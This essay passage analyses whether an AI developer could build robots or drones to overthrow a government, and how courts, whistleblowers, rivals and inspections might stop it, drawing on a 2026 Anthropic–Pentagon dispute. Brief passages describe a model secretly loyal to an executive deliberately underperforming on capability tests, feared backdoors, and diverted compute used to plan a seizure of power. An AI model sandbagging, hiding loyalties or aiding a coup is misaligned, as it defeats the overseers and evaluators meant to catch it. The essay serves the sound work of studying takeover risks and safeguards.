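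The exchange changed Davidson's view somewhat. He accepted that the clock should start later, when AI was much better than when it first matched people, because the company would then start with better robot designs. The scenario he then found most plausible has a six-month lead, $250 billion of physical capital and robots that double every month. That lead is still too short, since going from $250 billion to $400 trillion at a steady monthly doubling takes almost 11 months. To finish within six months, the doublings would have to keep getting faster, and Davidson said he would still bet against it.

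However, a company would not have to outgrow the world economy to overthrow one government. Suppose a firm produces 1% of a country's output while the other 99% grows by 3% a year. If the firm doubles its output every year, it overtakes the rest of the country when 2ᵗ = 99 × 1.03ᵗ, after about 7 years. If it doubles every three years, it needs about 23. These times assume that the rest of the country doesn't have the same robots. If the rest of the economy doubled every two years, a firm that doubled every year would need about 13 years to overtake it, and if both grew equally fast, the firm would never catch up.

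The firm could become dangerous well before it overtook everyone else. In the fastest case, it would pass a tenth of national output in less than four years, while most countries spend only a few percent of output on defence. If it switched all its factories to weapons, it could outproduce the state's arms makers for a time, though the army would still have decades of accumulated equipment. The government would also have had those four years to watch the firm grow.

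The open industrial route requires growth like this, and would take decades at the pace of today's robot makers. The secret route does not require it, because a developer could produce the 10,000 drones that Davidson had in mind without an industrial explosion, though their design would have to make up for their small number. The world made 16 million drones in 2025, or 10,000 every five or six hours, and Ukraine's drone makers went from small workshops to more than 2 million drones a year without building conventional factories first.

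## Whether a government would notice and stop it

Davidson and colleagues agree with sceptics that today somebody would notice a private army and shut it down long before it could challenge a national one, but they think advanced AI would change this. A sceptic can answer that most of what reveals a private army has little to do with how clever its designers are. A factory needs land, power and parts from outside suppliers, and its staff can talk. Rival companies have good AI too, and the state has courts, police and an army.

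### What there would be to see

A large force would be hard to hide. A company making a million humanoid robots a year would need more gears than the world's current supply for such robots, and the gear makers would know who was buying. A small force would be much easier to hide, since making 10,000 drones would not cause a noticeable shortage of parts.

Davidson replies that general-purpose robots are ambiguous. An official who walks through the factory sees machines that can lift, weld and carry, and the company has a good civilian reason for all of them. On the open industrial route, the government can see the operation but not the owner's intentions, so it has to decide whether to act against a lawful business because of what that business could do later. On the secret route, few people have a reason to inspect the equipment, though its purpose would be obvious to anyone who did.

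A developer would find it hard to disguise every step of building a force as civilian business. A delivery drone becomes a weapon only when someone arms it, and American makers of guns and explosives need federal licences. An untested force may also fail when it is first used, and tests are hard to pass off as deliveries.

### Who would report it

Hundreds of people help develop a leading AI model, and Davidson told 80,000 Hours that this is a real protection because one of them might notice tampering and report it. This protection would disappear if AI took over their work. He thinks the danger could start earlier, since an insider with broad access rights could run a side project while colleagues oversaw everything else. He estimates that 1% of a developer's computing power, quietly diverted, could do the work of a million capable people planning how to seize power.

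In late 2026 no developer had fully automated its research, so each still had employees who could witness a military build-up. Automation also removes only a company's own employees. Electricians, hauliers, bankers and equipment makers' sales staff work for other firms, and to do without them a company would have to take over much of its supply chain, which would take years of growth in public view.

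Whistleblowers offer much better protection against a hidden arsenal than against a lawful industry that the developer converts to military use only in the last few weeks. An employee who sees a factory making industrial robots has no wrongdoing to report. On the open industrial route, there may be no crime until the chief executive orders the conversion, and by then the company may have no employees left to report it.

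### Rivals with comparable AI

In November 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was the sole leader in AI. While that remains true, a government can use one developer's AI to look for signs that another is arming itself, and to design defences.

Davidson told 80,000 Hours that once one developer automates its research, that company alone could have the best system for a year. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to share their systems' strongest planning and general intellectual abilities with the public. Where that is too dangerous, they want developers to share them with auditors, oversight bodies, and both the executive and the legislature.

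### Courts, police and soldiers

Antitrust law is the obvious legal tool against a company that is taking over the economy, but Davidson objects that antitrust cases are slow. Two US cases support him. The government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020 and won in August 2024, and the remedies decision in September 2025 did not break up the company. The government sued AT&T in 1974, and the telephone monopoly broke up in 1984. A robot workforce that doubled every year would grow 32-fold in the five years that the Google case took.

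A government that feared an armed coup would be unlikely to begin with an antitrust suit, though. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills by executive order to head off a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court made him give them back within eight weeks because no law had authorised the seizure. A president who believed that a company was about to overthrow the government would have a much stronger case, and even a seizure that the courts overturned after eight weeks would give soldiers a long time inside the company's factories.

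Davidson's other answer is that a political ally might hold back enforcement. I think this is harder for a sceptic to answer, because a president who is free to act overnight is also free to do nothing. An ally could call the factories a national asset, order government agencies to leave them alone, and buy the first robots. The government would still have police and an army, but the people with the authority to send them in would not want to.

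### The US government against Anthropic

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) gave some idea of how hard and how fast a government can press an AI developer. The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

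US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the department had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 it asked the company to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using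 its products. Hegseth then barred all military contractors from doing business with the company. Several agencies cut Claude off within hours.

Anthropic was the first American company to be designated a supply chain risk, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted it in alarm.

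A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains that Hegseth had used two separate laws. Anthropic challenged him in two courts. In March, Judge Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures before her, and on 27 August she struck them down. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it, denied the company a fair chance to respond, and gone beyond what the law allowed.

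The appeals court in Washington instead sided with the government. In April it declined to pause the designation under the second law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

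In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree.

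This episode gives the sceptics a good deal of support. The government went from an ultimatum to a ban in three days, without waiting for a judge. It could do so because it had other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic this at their meeting, and OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break. By June the department had finished about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. If Anthropic had been the only company with AI that good, the department would have had to choose between accepting the company's terms and trying to take control of the product.

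The government continued to consider working with Anthropic even though rivals were available. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, his under secretary Emil Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, its new model. Judge Lin treated this as evidence that the government didn't really fear sabotage. It also suggests that a much bigger lead could protect a developer, since officials would be reluctant to act against a company whose systems they needed.

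The courts differed on how much evidence the government needed. Michael justified the designation in a four-page memo, warning that Claude might contain hidden backdoors and that Anthropic could disable it in the middle of a military operation. Judge Lin found nothing in the record to explain how. Anthropic could not reach, change or switch off a model once it was running on the department's systems. The appeals court majority accepted the prospect of a model shutting down unexpectedly as a reason for concern. Any government that moved early against a robot manufacturer would likewise be acting on a fear about the future, with little evidence. Whether it could go ahead might depend on which judges heard the case.

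The measures would do little against self-built hard power. Blacklisting a supplier from military systems cuts its income but leaves it with its staff, chips and buildings, and Anthropic still had one of the world's two best models in November. The Defense Production Act is more relevant, because it lets the government decide whose orders factories fill first. Hegseth threatened to use it and then chose the blacklist, so nobody learned how a developer or a court would have responded.

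### The export control on Fable 5

On 12 June the government used a different power, export controls, against the same company. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers in response. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic thought the government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable's use for finding software vulnerabilities, and the company called the problem narrow. The firm knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls this way.

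The order lasted 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew it in a letter dated 30 June, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Anthropic restored access to Fable the next day.

A government department can take a leading model off the market almost at once, which is a serious threat to a company that depends on selling access. But using this power to stop a coup could backfire. An export control restricts who else may have a model, but the company's American staff can keep running it on the company's own computers. For 18 days, the public lost access to two of the most capable AI systems while their developer still had them. That is a step towards the exclusive access that a company building its own force would need.

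Anthropic behaved like an ordinary business in both episodes. It sued, offered to help the department move to another supplier, and switched off its models when it received an order. Someone planning a coup would obey only as long as obeying was useful. Anthropic also had no robots or factories to resist with, so the government never had to use physical force.

These cases also don't show how the government would treat a company it was friendly with. If Judge Lin was right, officials went after Anthropic because of its public criticism, not any danger it posed. Officials who choose their targets that way might well overlook a dangerous company that flattered them. The appeals court saw no retaliation, but even on its view, the government acted because a developer had refused to do what it wanted, so it would not have had that reason to act against a developer that agreed to everything.

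### Safeguards for this path

To prevent self-built hard power, Davidson and colleagues propose that once AI becomes good enough at weapons research, private companies should not do such research without government supervision. The rule also covers small groups of officials, who would need oversight from both the executive and the legislature.

The Anthropic dispute shows how weak such oversight can be in practice. The supply chain law required Hegseth to consider milder measures and explain himself to congressional committees. He sent them letters, but the letters did not describe any milder measures the department had considered. To supervise weapons research, a legislature would need people who understood the technology and could demand answers, which is why Davidson and colleagues also recommend building technical expertise in both branches.

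**Testing for military research ability.** To help decide when oversight should start, they want companies and outside auditors to test whether models are becoming dangerously good at military research. They see two ways this could fail. When they wrote, no rule required a developer to disclose what its unreleased models could do. A model secretly loyal to the chief executive could also do badly on the tests on purpose.

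By autumn 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had outside evaluators embedded in the company. Such evaluators have a chance to see a model months before its release and to notice a lead opening up. But a company that invites evaluators in can usually remove them, and a chief executive planning a coup would want to. The arrangement would be much stronger if the law gave evaluators a right to stay and an official to report to, because even a sudden decision to remove them would then warn the government.

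**Oversight of factories that could make weapons.** An evaluator at an AI company is poorly placed to observe a factory, especially one that belongs to another firm. For example, Elon Musk runs both xAI and Tesla, but access to xAI's models would not include access to Tesla's robot production line. Davidson and colleagues want oversight of any machinery that could produce weapons good enough for a coup, whatever its owner built it for. They would have officials monitor any automated drone or robot factory that someone could convert quickly and discreetly, even before anyone tried to do so.

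The Chemical Weapons Convention is a good precedent for inspecting civilian factories that could make weapons. Under it, international inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants, partly because of what the equipment could make. No equivalent treaty covers robot factories. The officials who visit factories mostly check safety, fire risks and pollution, and have no reason to ask how soon the production line could make weapons.

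It is hard to decide which factories to inspect. Car makers can convert a plant to making robots in as little as six months, so a rule that covered every convertible factory would cover much of manufacturing. It would make more sense to start with breakout time, meaning how quickly a plant could switch to making weapons, and with who can order the switch. A highly automated plant that one person could switch in a week is a much higher priority for inspection than a car plant that would need half a year and the cooperation of thousands of workers.

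Davidson and colleagues also want autonomous weapons to have a remote off-switch that people control and that does not depend on the AI's judgement, with similar protections for civilian robots that someone could quickly repurpose. The switch would be a strong safeguard against a company if someone outside the company had designed or at least tested it, but a poor one against a president, who might end up controlling it.

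**AI that refuses to help.** Human workers can refuse an illegal order, and automation removes that check. To restore some of it, Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to refuse illegal orders too. They also want companies to log how staff use AI internally and review the logs for suspicious patterns, because much of the preparation for a coup looks like legitimate work when each request is viewed alone. For a company on the open industrial route, nearly all of the preparation would be legitimate, so the AI's refusal would matter at the very end, when the owner told the robots to start making weapons.

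A company that trains its own AI can also train a version that never refuses. Davidson and colleagues therefore want security that holds even against senior executives, and auditors with access to the models' inner workings, the training data and preferably the code. They don't claim that these measures would stop a determined leader with enough time, but they hope that many people would consider a coup only if the means were already at hand. A chief executive might get the idea from an unrestricted AI that points out how easy a coup would be, and might never start without access to such an AI.

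Contracts are a weaker version of the same safeguard. Anthropic's two restrictions were terms of use. It had no technical means to enforce them and couldn't see what the department did with Claude. Davidson and colleagues had counted on such terms because a government can't change them on its own. In 2026 the government didn't need to change them, because it could punish Anthropic and hire another supplier.

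The appeals court's ruling may also discourage developers from building AI that can refuse orders. According to Defense News, one reason the majority accepted for the blacklist was the danger that "overly constrained" models might stop working during a military operation. Armies have good reason to worry about that, but a supplier that wants military contracts now has a reason to build AI that cannot refuse orders, including an order to take part in a coup.
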